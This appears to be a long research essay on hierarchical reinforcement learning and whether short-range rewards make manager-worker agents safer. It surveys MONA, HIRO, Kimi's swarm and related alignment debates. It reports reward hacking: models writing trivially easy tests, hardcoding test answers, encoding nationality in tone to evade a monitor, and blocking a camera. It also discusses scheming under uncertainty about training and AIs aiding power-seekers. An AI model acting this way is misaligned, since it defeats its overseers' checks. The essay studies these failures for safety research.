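HiPER computes the credit for the keep-or-switch decision by comparing two estimated returns, regardless of how long the subgoal has lasted. STAC, a method by Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues, also accounts for the subgoal's age. Like HiPER, it first rescales the credits in each batch to a standard spread. It then subtracts 0.1 from the credit for SWITCH if the current subgoal is only one turn old, or from the credit for KEEP if the subgoal has lasted eight turns or more.

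For example, a SWITCH after one turn with a rescaled credit of 0.05 ends up at −0.05, so the model becomes less likely to repeat it. A SWITCH with a credit of 0.5 still has 0.4, so the model can abandon a bad subgoal at once when the benefit is clear. Harb and colleagues' deliberation cost, by contrast, penalized an option every time it stopped but never for continuing too long. STAC leaves the rewards, the value functions and the credit for subgoals and actions unchanged.

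The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) from each of three training runs.

| Model | Task | HiPER | HiPER with STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | ALFWorld | 83.3 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | WebShop | 61.4 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ALFWorld | 28.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | WebShop | 1.8 | 17.6 |

With Qwen3-0.6B, switches after a single turn fell to 7 per cent of turns on ALFWorld and 15 per cent on WebShop, and subgoals lasted 4.0 and 2.9 turns on average. However, three runs leave a lot of uncertainty, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first gain in the table runs from 0.2 to 16 points. On the 1.5-billion-weight model that Peng and colleagues had used, the gain was only 3.9 points. The researchers didn't test a simple ban on switching after one turn, which might work as well.

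Longer-lasting subgoals aren't always better. When Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.1 to 0.4, switches after one turn fell further, to 2 per cent, but success on ALFWorld dropped from 91.4 to 87.5 per cent.

### Why shared weights undo the separation

STAC makes HiPER's subgoals last, but it doesn't separate the worker from the manager. A single network produces both the subgoal and the action in one output. If a subgoal leads to a successful purchase twenty turns later, training strengthens it by changing the same weights that determine the next click. Even if the designers went back to strict reward hiding and gave actions credit only for completing the current subgoal, the task reward would still reach the worker through the weights it shares with the manager. HIRO could hide the task reward from its worker because its two policies were separate networks.

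The worker also has all the manager's information, because the same model writes the action after reading everything it used to choose the subgoal. Since it can also reuse the internal calculations it made while choosing, it can act directly on the task description and ignore the subgoal. The design of FeUdal Networks makes the action depend on the subgoal, but HiPER's output format only puts the subgoal before the action.

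One way to measure this dependence would be to replace the model's subgoal with one that doesn't serve the task, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and count how often the action follows the replacement. HIRO's worker would head for the new target because it has no other information about where to go. A model that has read the whole task might ignore the replacement. The result would also show how much people can rely on the written subgoals to understand what the agent is doing.

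Developers can use the same weights for the manager and the worker and still restore part of the separation by calling the model twice and giving the second call only the subgoal. The worker then lacks the task description, but it still has whatever planning ability and habits the network acquired when it was trained as a manager.

### A trained manager over frozen workers

Moonshot AI's swarm freezes its workers, so the current task reward does not train them. The manager, which the company calls the orchestrator, can create workers, give each a subtask and run them at the same time. The workers run on fixed checkpoints from an intermediate stage of training. Only the manager learns, and it treats the workers' answers as observations, much as HIRO's manager did when Nachum and colleagues froze its worker.

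According to *Kimi K2.5*, training the manager and workers together would be unstable and would make credit hard to assign. Whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which workers did their jobs well. If the workers stay fixed, changes in the results are better evidence about the manager's choices.

The manager's reward has three parts:

λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the manager for creating workers, because otherwise it tends to do everything itself. But a manager can exploit this bonus by creating many workers with nothing useful to do, so the middle term rewards it for subtasks that workers complete. Unlike in a feudal system, the manager, not the worker, earns the reward for a completed subtask. The last term measures the quality of the final result, and it is the only one left by the end of training because both bonuses shrink to zero.

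Moonshot also limits the time a job takes, measured in "critical steps". The count for each stage is the manager's steps plus those of the slowest worker. If the manager takes one step and starts three workers that need 20, 30 and 50 steps, the stage takes 51 critical steps. Splitting the longest subtask into two of 25 steps would reduce the total to 31, but splitting the shortest would not change it.

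On searches that collect many items from the web, the swarm scored 79.0 per cent on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, compared with 72.8 per cent for a single agent, and cut the time by a factor of up to 4.5. Some of the higher score may come from doing more work, because each worker has its own allowance of steps.

These workers can plan and carry out long searches of their own. The footnotes to Kimi's announcement give limits of 15 steps for the manager and 100 for the workers on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Freezing a worker stops it from learning from the manager's task reward, but doesn't shorten its horizon or remove what it learned before the freeze.

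The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found that Kimi K2.5 was the only industrial system in its collection whose developer had publicly reported training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. K2.5 uses up to 100 workers, and its successor, K2.6, uses up to 300.

### Workers with their own networks

In HERAKLES, the worker has its own small network and keeps gaining skills. The agent plays Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game about gathering materials and making tools. When the agent masters a goal, HERAKLES compiles the skill into the worker. The manager, a language model, can then call on that skill with a single command instead of working through the steps again.

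The manager and worker have separate weights, but long-range competence moves from the manager to the worker as training goes on. Early commands require only a few movements, but if "make a wooden pickaxe" becomes a single command, the worker must gather the wood and build a table in the right order without further instructions.

Robot developers often train the lower level by imitation. In Hi Robot, one model takes camera images and a person's request and writes a short instruction such as "pick up the lettuce". A second model, the worker, turns the instruction into arm movements. It learned to do this from recordings of people operating robots, so, like the worker in SHARSA, it receives neither a task reward nor an intrinsic one. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (2025) uses a single model for both levels. The model first writes the next subtask and then produces the movements.

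A worker trained by imitation can still learn behaviour that serves the larger task. Someone who plans to pour coffee next will put a cup down the right way up and within reach. A robot that copies this movement leaves the cup in a good position for the next subgoal, even though it was never rewarded for doing so.

### A million moves with one agent per move

Meyerson and colleagues made the worker's job as short as possible. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments in 2025, language models that wrote out the whole solution succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed with more.

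The MAKER system makes separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call receives the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new positions. The system collects answers until one has appeared three more times than any other, then uses the positions in that answer for the next move. It discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format, because these often come from confused reasoning.

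If each answer is correct with probability p and every wrong answer names the same wrong move, the chance of completing s moves without an error is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

where k is the lead required to win a vote. With p = 0.999, a system that accepts the first answer has practically no chance of finishing a million moves. A lead of two votes gives it a 35 per cent chance, and a lead of three gives it 99.9 per cent. MAKER completed the puzzle without a single error.

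The formula assumes that errors at a given step are independent, which isn't always true. One move took 18 rounds of voting because the model repeatedly mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one, though the correct move still won.

The prompt gave every agent the entire strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. This rule determines every move in the solution, so no agent had to look ahead. A simple loop replaced the manager, and the long-range planning was finished before the first call. Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested execution, not insight. They also note that language models often suggest this strategy when asked to solve the puzzle, so a model could have supplied it in one call that covered the whole puzzle, before the million short ones.

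MAKER therefore shows that components that look one step ahead can reliably carry out a very long plan, but not that they can produce one. In a smaller experiment by Meyerson and colleagues on multiplication, agents also divided the problems. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on the parts. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers. But people have known good ways to break up multiplication for centuries, and a business plan or a research project is much harder to divide.

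Meyerson and colleagues argue that tiny steps would make AI systems safer, because developers could restrict what each agent observes, check its work and make it harder for agents to collude. This is plausible for the puzzle, since anyone can check a move against the rule. For tasks without a known rule, the whole system's safety would also depend on whatever produced the steps.

### Subgoals already inside one network

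Kobayashi and colleagues found subgoals in networks that had learned only to predict what comes next. Their tasks required a simulated ant, or a simpler agent on a grid, to visit coloured places in a set order. They trained each network on recordings of experts doing easier versions of the task, without rewards or labels for where the expert was going. The network learned to predict the next action and the next observation, with the observation given less weight in the training objective.

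In the grid world, a linear classifier could identify the expert's current destination from the network's internal activity. Training on one step at a time had therefore produced a representation of goals that last many steps.

The researchers then used these representations to control behaviour. At a layer near the middle of the network, they changed the activity e by the rule

e ← e + U · e

where U is a matrix of learned numbers, one matrix for each destination. While the matrix for blue is active, the network guides the ant to the blue place. By switching between matrices in the right order, the researchers got the network to complete longer sequences than any in its training data, in new orders.

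They next trained a manager to choose the matrices itself. At each step, a gate determined whether to keep the current command or replace it. During this stage, the manager had access to each whole recording, including the expert's future actions. It learned to switch almost exactly when the expert changed destination, although no one had marked these moments. Unlike STAC, it needed no penalty on switching, but its training limited how much information the commands could carry.

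In the final stage, Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the part that reads the future with a policy that receives only past activity. They trained this policy by reinforcement learning, with a single reward for completing the whole sequence, and kept everything else frozen. Without the manager, the network had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a sequence through random variation in its actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the network's actions did not succeed within a million episodes, while training the manager succeeded in most attempts at the new tasks. A manager that had to issue a new command at every step started well but failed to improve, so lasting commands helped with credit assignment as well as exploration.

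Freezing the worker was essential. When the researchers trained the worker and the manager together, later reinforcement learning almost always failed. The manager usually issued one command at the start and kept it for the whole sequence, much as a single option can take over a whole task.

In this system, as in HIRO, the task reward trains only the manager, so by that measure the separation is equally strict. But the worker already represented the experts' goals, and the manager selected among them. A worker can therefore have the means to pursue goals over many steps even if it never received a task reward and was scored on only one prediction at a time during training. The manager's commands are matrices rather than sentences, which makes them harder to inspect than HiPER's.

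The researchers built these tasks out of distinct subgoals and trained small networks from scratch for each environment. They have not yet applied the method to a large language model, where subgoals may be less distinct and harder to find.

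## What a short-range reward does and does not rule out in the worker

A network trained on a short-range signal can still contain long-range structure, as Kobayashi and colleagues' worker did. But such training doesn't reward a worker for preparing for the distant future, which removes one reason for it to do so.

### The incentive argument

Suppose the parcel robot's worker loses 1 for every step it takes, and it can spend two extra steps wedging a door open to save five steps on a later subgoal. If its return covers both subgoals, wedging the door gains it 3, and training makes the behaviour more likely. If the return stops at the end of the current subgoal, the worker only loses 2, and training makes the behaviour less likely. The shorter return also discourages harmful preparations, such as covering a sensor that will check the next delivery, even if the developers don't notice or understand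 them, because the worker never gets credit for the later benefit.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this for MONA, their method in which each action earns an immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of its future usefulness. They draw the training set-up as a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could increase its return by controlling that variable directly. In a graph with a single decision, this requires a path of arrows from the agent's action to the variable, and from there to a reward that counts towards the return. The theorem states what the agent has a control incentive on when it takes action aᵢ:

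Ordinary reinforcement learning: sᵢ, …, s_T and rᵢ, …, r_T

MONA: sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ

Here sᵢ is the state that the action directly affects, T is the last step, rᵢᴵ is the immediate reward and rᵢᴬ is the overseer's approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, arrows run from the action through successive states to every later reward. Under MONA the action still affects later states, but no arrow leads from them to a reward credited to the action.

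By the same criterion, a worker whose return ends with its subgoal has a control incentive on states up to that point but not on later ones. Among the systems described so far, HAC comes closest to this. By contrast, HIRO's learning rule bootstraps past the end of the subgoal, the worker in FeUdal Networks also receives task reward, and HiPER's worker shares its weights with a manager that learns from the whole task.

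The theorem does not remove the agent's incentive to mislead the person or program that scores the current step. A MONA agent could earn reward by making a bad action look promising to the overseer, and a worker could earn reward by triggering the test for subgoal completion without completing the subgoal.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues checked the argument in three settings where an early action can corrupt a later reward. In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) solves programming problems in two steps. It first writes ten tests for the program, and a second model scores them for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. It then writes the program, which is scored on the share of those tests it passes. This score counts ten times as much as the score for the tests.

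This encourages the model to write easy tests. One problem in the dataset is to write a program that determines whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests use isosceles triangles, every test is correct, but a program that always answers "True" passes.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests, which earned it a high measured reward even though its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA version used the same scores but gave the test-writing step no credit for the program's later success. It earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. Both versions tried easy tests during training, so MONA's advantage didn't come from never discovering them. The pattern held across ten training runs per method. However, the researchers had to prompt the model to program badly at first so that training had something to improve, and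 they think this affected how it explored.

In the second setting, the model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while cash flow predicts it 70 per cent of the time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions became much worse when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA model decided about 70 per cent of applications correctly, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

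Both experiments have only two steps, but the early step resembles a worker's position in a hierarchy. A worker could leave the agent in a state that makes its next subgoal easier, or leave a mark it will recognise later. If it gets no credit for anything after the current subgoal, training does not reward either habit.

The third setting, a small grid world, has longer episodes. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole, which earns it a reward of 1. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, the episode continues and it can collect the reward twice. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward, so blocking the camera increases the total whenever it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

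Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps of future reward the agent took into account, and gave it approval based on the values of a policy that solves the task as intended. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised a single step correctly pushed one box into the hole, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task. Even with a lot of noise, though, some horizons were long enough for the agent to solve the task without learning to block the camera.

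A ten-step subgoal puts a worker between these extremes. The worker's return covers several steps, so it can learn any trick whose preparation and reward both fit within the subgoal. A robot whose manager issues a command every 500 steps could learn far more elaborate tricks. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that an agent can't do unacceptable harm within it, and the same advice would apply to the length of a subgoal.

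Shortening an agent's horizon doesn't always make it safer. If blocking the camera itself earned a small reward, a short-sighted agent might do it and then find the second box within reach. Farquhar and colleagues also construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the short-sighted choice leads to the better long-term outcome. They consider such accidents much less dangerous than deliberate optimisation towards a trick, but the possibility of accidents prevents a general proof that myopic training rules out long-range reward hacking.

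### Subgoals reached by bad means

A worker with a short-range reward can still misbehave within its subgoal. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming experiment, the MONA model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA had no effect on this behaviour because it needed no preparation in the first step. The researchers discouraged it with a penalty for long programs.

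The reward for a subgoal usually specifies where the worker should end up but not how it should get there. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, measured the consequences in two simulated environments. In Rescue World, an agent delivers supplies and should avoid hazardous zones while carrying them. In iTHOR, a household simulator, an agent moves apples and eggs from a table to a sink and should keep away from a stool when fetching or delivering an egg. Workers rewarded only for completing subtasks broke these rules, and none of the five training runs in either environment reached the best possible score for following them.

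The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, turn the written rules into code for an extra reward. The worker's total reward became

r_p(s, o, a) + r_L(s, o, a)

where r_p rewards progress on the current subtask o, and r_L rewards or penalises taking action a in state s during that subtask. They compared this with an extra reward that could depend on the state and the action but not on the subtask. In the table, a score closer to zero means fewer violations.

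| Environment | Worker's reward | Average score for following the rule | Policies with the best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | Subtask only | −16.5 | 0% |
| Rescue World | Plus a rule that ignores the subtask | −2.6 | 63% |
| Rescue World | Plus a rule that depends on the subtask | −0.7 | 77% |
| iTHOR | Subtask only | −23.4 | 0% |
| iTHOR | Plus a rule that ignores the subtask | −35.2 | 0% |
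| iTHOR | Plus a rule that depends on the subtask | −3.8 | 75% |

In Rescue World, the state shows whether the agent is carrying supplies, so both versions of the rule worked fairly well. In iTHOR, it is hard to tell from the state alone whether the agent is on its way to fetch an egg. The version without the subtask therefore penalised the agent only when it picked up or put down an object, and the worker walked past the stool as before. The averages for the generated rewards exclude rewards under which the agent failed to finish the whole task, so they measure how well the method works after developers have discarded its failures.

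The extra reward applies during the worker's current subtask, so it corrects the worker's methods without lengthening its horizon. However, it covers only the rules that designers thought to write down. They would have to foresee, for example, that a worker might silence an alarm on its way through a door. The argument that a short-range reward gives the worker no incentive to pursue later rewards does not depend on such a list.

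### How a worker affects its next command

The worker also influences the commands it receives, because the manager gradually learns which ones work. If the parcel robot's worker often falls on the stairs, a manager that learns from successful deliveries will start sending it to the lift, and the worker's subgoals will become easier.

Training encourages the worker to exploit this only if its return includes rewards from later subgoals, as in the earlier example of stopping a metre short of the target. In that case, the worker has an incentive to control the manager's command.

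Even without this incentive, the two levels can develop bad behaviour together. Suppose the worker cuts through a flower bed whenever its subgoal is across a courtyard, because that route is shortest. Deliveries arrive sooner, so the manager learns to send the robot through the courtyard more often. Training has then made the shortcut more frequent, even though the worker's return never extends beyond the courtyard and the manager only chose destinations. Penalizing damage in the worker's reward would address this directly. Penalizing it only in the manager's reward would teach the manager to avoid the courtyard, but the worker would still cut through the flower bed when sent across.

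### Selection between whole agents

Developers can also reintroduce a long horizon without changing the worker's reward, by choosing which agents to keep. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Its reward at each step is:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
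|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers its reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. With a discount factor of 0, only the immediate gain should matter, so a myopic learner passes the test if it defects.

Agents that learned by a basic policy-gradient method with γ = 0 almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, but agents in large populations often ended up cooperating. Although the individual updates favoured defection, selection favoured agents that were already benefiting from their past cooperation. Larger populations and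 more frequent selection made cooperation more common.

A longer time span explains only part of the effect, because cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation because an agent's present and past behavior are correlated. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it starts the current step in a better position and scores higher.

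The same correlation misled a plain Q-learner trained without a population. If both previous actions were equally common, its estimates would average 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But the agent usually repeated its last action, so it cooperated mostly on steps worth 0 and defected mostly on steps worth −0.5. The two estimates became almost equal, and in three of five runs the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

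The agent in this test couldn't observe its previous action. A worker that receives the current state and its subgoal is more likely to distinguish a good action from a good starting position, provided those inputs include whatever its earlier behaviour changed. Better inputs would not protect it against selection between agents, which copies whichever policy scores best overall.

For example, suppose a company trains 50 parcel robots and regularly replaces the least successful with copies of those that deliver the most, including their workers. A worker that wedges doors open loses a little intrinsic reward each time, and its own updates discourage the habit, but its robot delivers more parcels and so gets copied. Keeping only the best checkpoint at the end of training is a much weaker form of the same selection.

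Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves the agents between copies of the environment so that each one's investment benefits another. This reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without selection, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some tests with ten agents and selection at every step. For the parcel robots, it would mean moving workers between buildings after each subgoal. Context swapping didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made recommendations more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further.

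### The dispute over training and cognition

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes agents less competent and doesn't necessarily produce myopic cognition. Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the MONA paper, agreed with the second point. He thought myopic training wasn't particularly likely to give a generally intelligent system myopic cognition, and didn't consider such cognition a major benefit of the method.

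Shah's defence was that people make less dangerous mistakes when they judge actions than when they specify rewards for outcomes. A small error in an outcome reward can make a catastrophic plan the highest-scoring one. If the reward is based on approval, that plan would score highly only if the overseer approved its steps. Shah gave the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles to collect points. A person judging its moves would not have approved them.

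Ngo illustrated the effect on competence with an agent that sends an email. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can wait for the reply before giving a high or low reward, and the algorithm then attributes that reward to the email. In myopic training, the overseer must judge immediately whether the email was a good idea. Shah replied that the overseer could wait for the whole sequence and then judge each action. Ngo objected that this would bring back the original problem, because if a series of actions tricked the overseer into admiring the final result, all of them would earn approval. The MONA experiments later supported this objection, as reward hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues computed approval from later outcomes.

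Ngo also doubted that approval avoids the dangers of outcome rewards. If an overseer approves actions according to how many berries they will help collect, the agent has much the same reason to acquire resources and power as one that earns a reward per berry. Shah answered that the overseer would disapprove once the agent tried to seize power. They agreed that they differed mainly over whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Shah expected that people could, as long as the overseer remained more capable than the agent.

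The email problem affects a subgoal-driven worker less, since a formula can score each movement towards a target without predicting whether the target is useful, but Ngo's point about cognition applies to it in full. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might reason about its own goals while it acts and choose a single step that commits its future selves to those goals. Training wouldn't reward this, but an agent that training favours for its other abilities might do it anyway. A participant in the discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) accepts that short-term training could accidentally produce long-term desires and gives this as a reason for using MONA, but objects to the conclusion that such training is doomed.

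Different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, if a good manager always sets subgoals on the way to the parcel's destination, a worker that wants to reach subgoals and one that wants to deliver parcels will behave almost identically. Their behaviour would differ when the manager gave a bad command. Under strict reward hiding, only the worker that obeys a useless command gets its full reward, so a manager's early mistakes may help to train out the goal of delivering parcels.

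A worker with only short-range goals could still reason about the distant future. Carlsmith imagines a person who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year and asks an AI for the next steps. The AI cares only about its immediate reward for each suggestion. If the person can recognise good suggestions but not invent them, the AI's best strategy is to work out steps that really do lead to the money, which requires predicting a year ahead. If the person is easily fooled, the AI will probably suggest a plan that looks good but fails, rather than a plan for the AI to take power.

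Carlsmith thinks such a system would be quite a bit safer than one whose own goal is the long-term result. But he warns that developers may not have enough control over an AI's goals to build one, and that someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-sighted agent into a dangerous long-range one.

### Short-sighted agents that reason about other copies

Even a worker that cared only about immediate reward might sometimes act as if it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* explores this possibility with a button that gives a reward of 1 immediately and a penalty of 10 in the next episode. Such a worker should press the button, so declining to press it would look like concern for the future.

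But suppose the agent knows its predecessor reasoned the same way. If it decides to press, its predecessor probably pressed too, which would make its total for the episode 1 − 10 = −9. If it decides not to press, its predecessor probably didn't press either, and its total would be 0. An agent that treats its own decision as evidence about its predecessor's would therefore not press, even though its decision can't change what the predecessor did. The essay compares this restraint to deception, in which an agent gives up reward during training for the sake of something later.

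Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect. If pressing the button imposes the penalty on every agent after step 1,000, an agent that doesn't know which step it has reached may be among those penalized, and it would refrain from pressing if it thought the chance of this was above 10 per cent. Similarly, an AI that cannot tell whether it is in training or in use might behave deceptively because it thinks it may already be in use.

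The essay suggests designing agents with a limited decision theory, so that they always defect against their own copies and never wonder which step they are at. But such agents do worse on many problems, which gives them a reason to change how they make decisions. One comment on the essay argues that ordinary policy-gradient training already teaches reward-seeking agents to defect if they face such situations during training, while selection between whole policies might teach them to cooperate. This fits the results of Krueger and colleagues, whose myopic learners cooperated far more often once the system selected between agents.

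*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) distinguishes a reward-seeking AI that maximises reward only in its current episode from one that also counts reward for other models with the same weights. The two motivations are very similar, but a worker with the broader motivation might give up reward on its own subgoal to benefit another copy.

The reward could also come from outside the training process, a possibility raised in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, a February 2026 post by Mallen of Redwood Research. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) treats reward-seekers as one kind of AI that pursues influence over deployment or something that leads closely to it. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), such AIs often take little to satisfy, so people or other AIs trying to take power could easily win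 their help. They might even respond to incentives from someone who has no access to the AI project. A worker's short horizon would provide little protection against an outsider who could immediately offer the worker something it wanted.

These possibilities require a worker that can represent its own training, its copies or an outsider's offer. HIRO's worker receives the ant's posture and a target position, and nothing in its inputs or training would lead it to represent any of these. A language model used as a frozen worker has already been trained on text about all of them.

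## Where the long-range planning goes

HAC's three-level agents can act for up to 1,000 steps, even though each level is limited to ten decisions per goal. Such systems seem to get long-range results without a far-sighted agent, but that depends on what the manager contributes and on whether a manager and a worker together count as one agent.

### The argument from short-sighted workers

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

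1. The system reliably produces results that lie hundreds of steps away.
2. Only the worker acts in the environment, because the manager does nothing but issue commands.
3. The worker aims at nothing beyond its current subgoal.
4. A far-sighted agent is one that acts in order to bring about distant results.
5. Therefore the system produces distant results without a far-sighted agent.

HIRO's success on Ant Push shows that such results are possible. The claim about the worker's aims is less secure, since a worker trained over short ranges may still have longer-range goals. The weakest step is the claim that only the worker acts. The manager acts too, because its commands are its actions and the worker is part of its environment.

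HIRO also trains its manager with a long horizon. The manager's discount factor of 0.99 per decision gives an effective horizon of 100 decisions, or 1,000 steps, twice the length of an episode.

### Two deliveries that look the same to the worker

The manager must do more than relay messages, as a small example shows. Suppose the parcel robot always leaves the same office with a sealed parcel, which belongs in the east room in one task and the west room in the other. The building and the available commands are the same in both tasks. The worker receives the robot's state s and the current command g, but not the address, so its policy π(a | s, g) is the same in both tasks.

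If the source of the commands also ignores the address, the robot behaves the same way in both tasks. Suppose it ends up in the east room with probability p. It then ends up in the west room with a probability of at most 1 − p, so its average success rate over the two tasks is at most

[p + (1 − p)] / 2 = 1/2

If the target is equally likely to be in any of N rooms, a worker that isn't told which one can succeed at most 1/N of the time, however skilful it is. For 1,024 rooms, that is less than 0.1 per cent. A manager that knows the address can raise the figure to 100 per cent by choosing correctly at ten left-or-right junctions. The relocation objection is that hiding the target from the worker only moves the job of taking it into account to whatever issues the commands.

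HIRO's Ant Maze task resembles this construction. According to *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, each training episode uses a new target drawn at random from a square 24 units wide, while the maze stays the same. In the released code, only the manager receives this target. In Ant Push the target never moves, so the manager doesn't need it as an input, and training can build the route into the manager's weights.

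The construction shows only which part of the system chooses between the two tasks. The worker may still do all the route-finding if one command covers the whole journey. The construction also doesn't show how the manager chooses, and a card with two entries, one for each address, would be enough for that.

### The dispute under Hubinger's essay

The same objection dominates the comments on alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021). Hubinger's example of an optimiser whose objective covers only its next action is a system whose only goal is to output whatever HCH would. HCH is an idealised process in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies.

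Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, asked how such a system could design a nanosystem, a molecular machine whose effects have to unfold over hours or days. In his view, this work is far-sighted even if short-sighted parts do it, just as a computer's work can be far-sighted even though its transistors contain no models of the future.

A commenter called TekhneMakre read this as a kind of conservation law. If an AI's plans bring about chosen distant results, the AI must have reasoned about distant results. If a large assembly of short-sighted reasoners produces such plans, either the reasoners weren't short-sighted or the assembly is a far-sighted reasoner built out of them. Yudkowsky endorsed this reading. Another commenter, johnswentworth, put it more bluntly, paraphrasing Yudkowsky as claiming that a myopic solver can't solve a non-myopic problem. He expected Yudkowsky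 to add that the far-sightedness had moved into HCH.

Hubinger accepted the conservation law but rejected the paraphrased claim, and pointed out that the essay proposes a single optimiser rather than an assembly. The optimiser would reason about the distant future as well as any other system, but only to work out which output matches HCH's. A commenter, dxu, who was trying to reconstruct Yudkowsky's view, objected that this only moves the problem to the original, because an imitation good enough to be useful would also copy any deception in it. Hubinger agreed, and answered that developers should choose an original that doesn't deceive. They would still need the imitation because HCH is far too inefficient to run directly.

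Richard Ngo asked why a system trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to plan for the long term anyway. Hubinger conceded that training on imitation alone would probably produce the wrong goal. The essay relies on further steps, including tools that check during training whether the model is still myopic.

Both sides therefore expected some reasoning about distant results, but they disagreed about whether a system can do it without wanting those results. A manager–worker hierarchy doesn't settle this in Hubinger's favour, because his optimiser would think far ahead while caring only about its output, whereas HIRO's manager learns directly from distant reward. HCH is also supposed to be trustworthy because people do the thinking in it, and that reason doesn't apply to a manager trained to maximise deliveries.

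In one comment, Donald Hobson suggested designing nanosystems by having a computer search all arrangements of 100 atoms for the best small part, such as a logic gate. Engineers would then use those parts to copy an existing microprocessor design. In this hierarchy, each search has a narrow target, and Hobson says any long-term planning comes from the engineers.

A later comment by TurnTrout gives a reason to believe the conservation law. If one of two roads to a shop may be closed, a plan that reliably gets someone there has to include different actions depending on which road it is. A complicated plan can meet many such obstacles, and whatever carries it out reliably must respond differently to each. But responding to an obstacle doesn't require predicting anything, since a driver who has learned to turn right at a "road closed" sign also reaches the shop.

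### Managers that react and managers that search

The managers of FeUdal Networks and HIRO choose subgoals without simulating possible futures. In FeUdal Networks, a recurrent network outputs each direction in one pass. Vezhnevets and colleagues used their assumption about the worker's movements only to derive the training rule. HIRO's manager is simpler, a network with two hidden layers of 300 units and no memory. It doesn't compare alternative subgoals when it acts, because the value function that evaluates them is needed only for training.

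Neither design has a built-in procedure for consequentialist cognition. HIRO's manager sends the ant to the left in Ant Push because going left led to more reward in earlier attempts. The conservation law should therefore be widened to say that something has to take distant results into account, but this can happen during training, through millions of steps of trial and error. The finished manager may only store the outcome, which covers only situations similar to those in training. If the block started somewhere else, HIRO's manager would probably still send the ant on the old detour.

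*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced Director, a system whose manager learns from an explicit model of the future. The model compresses camera images into states of 1,024 numbers and learns to predict the next state and the reward. Every eight steps, the manager picks one of 8⁸ (about 17 million) codes, and a decoder turns the code into a target state. The worker's only reward is for similarity to that target. The manager and worker both learn from 16-step sequences generated by the model. Each sequence covers only two manager decisions, so value estimates are used to account for later rewards.

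Despite the word "planning" in its paper's title, Director doesn't search for a plan when it acts. It updates its estimate of the current state, the manager outputs a code in one pass, and the worker chooses an action. Director uses the world model's predictions of future states only during training.

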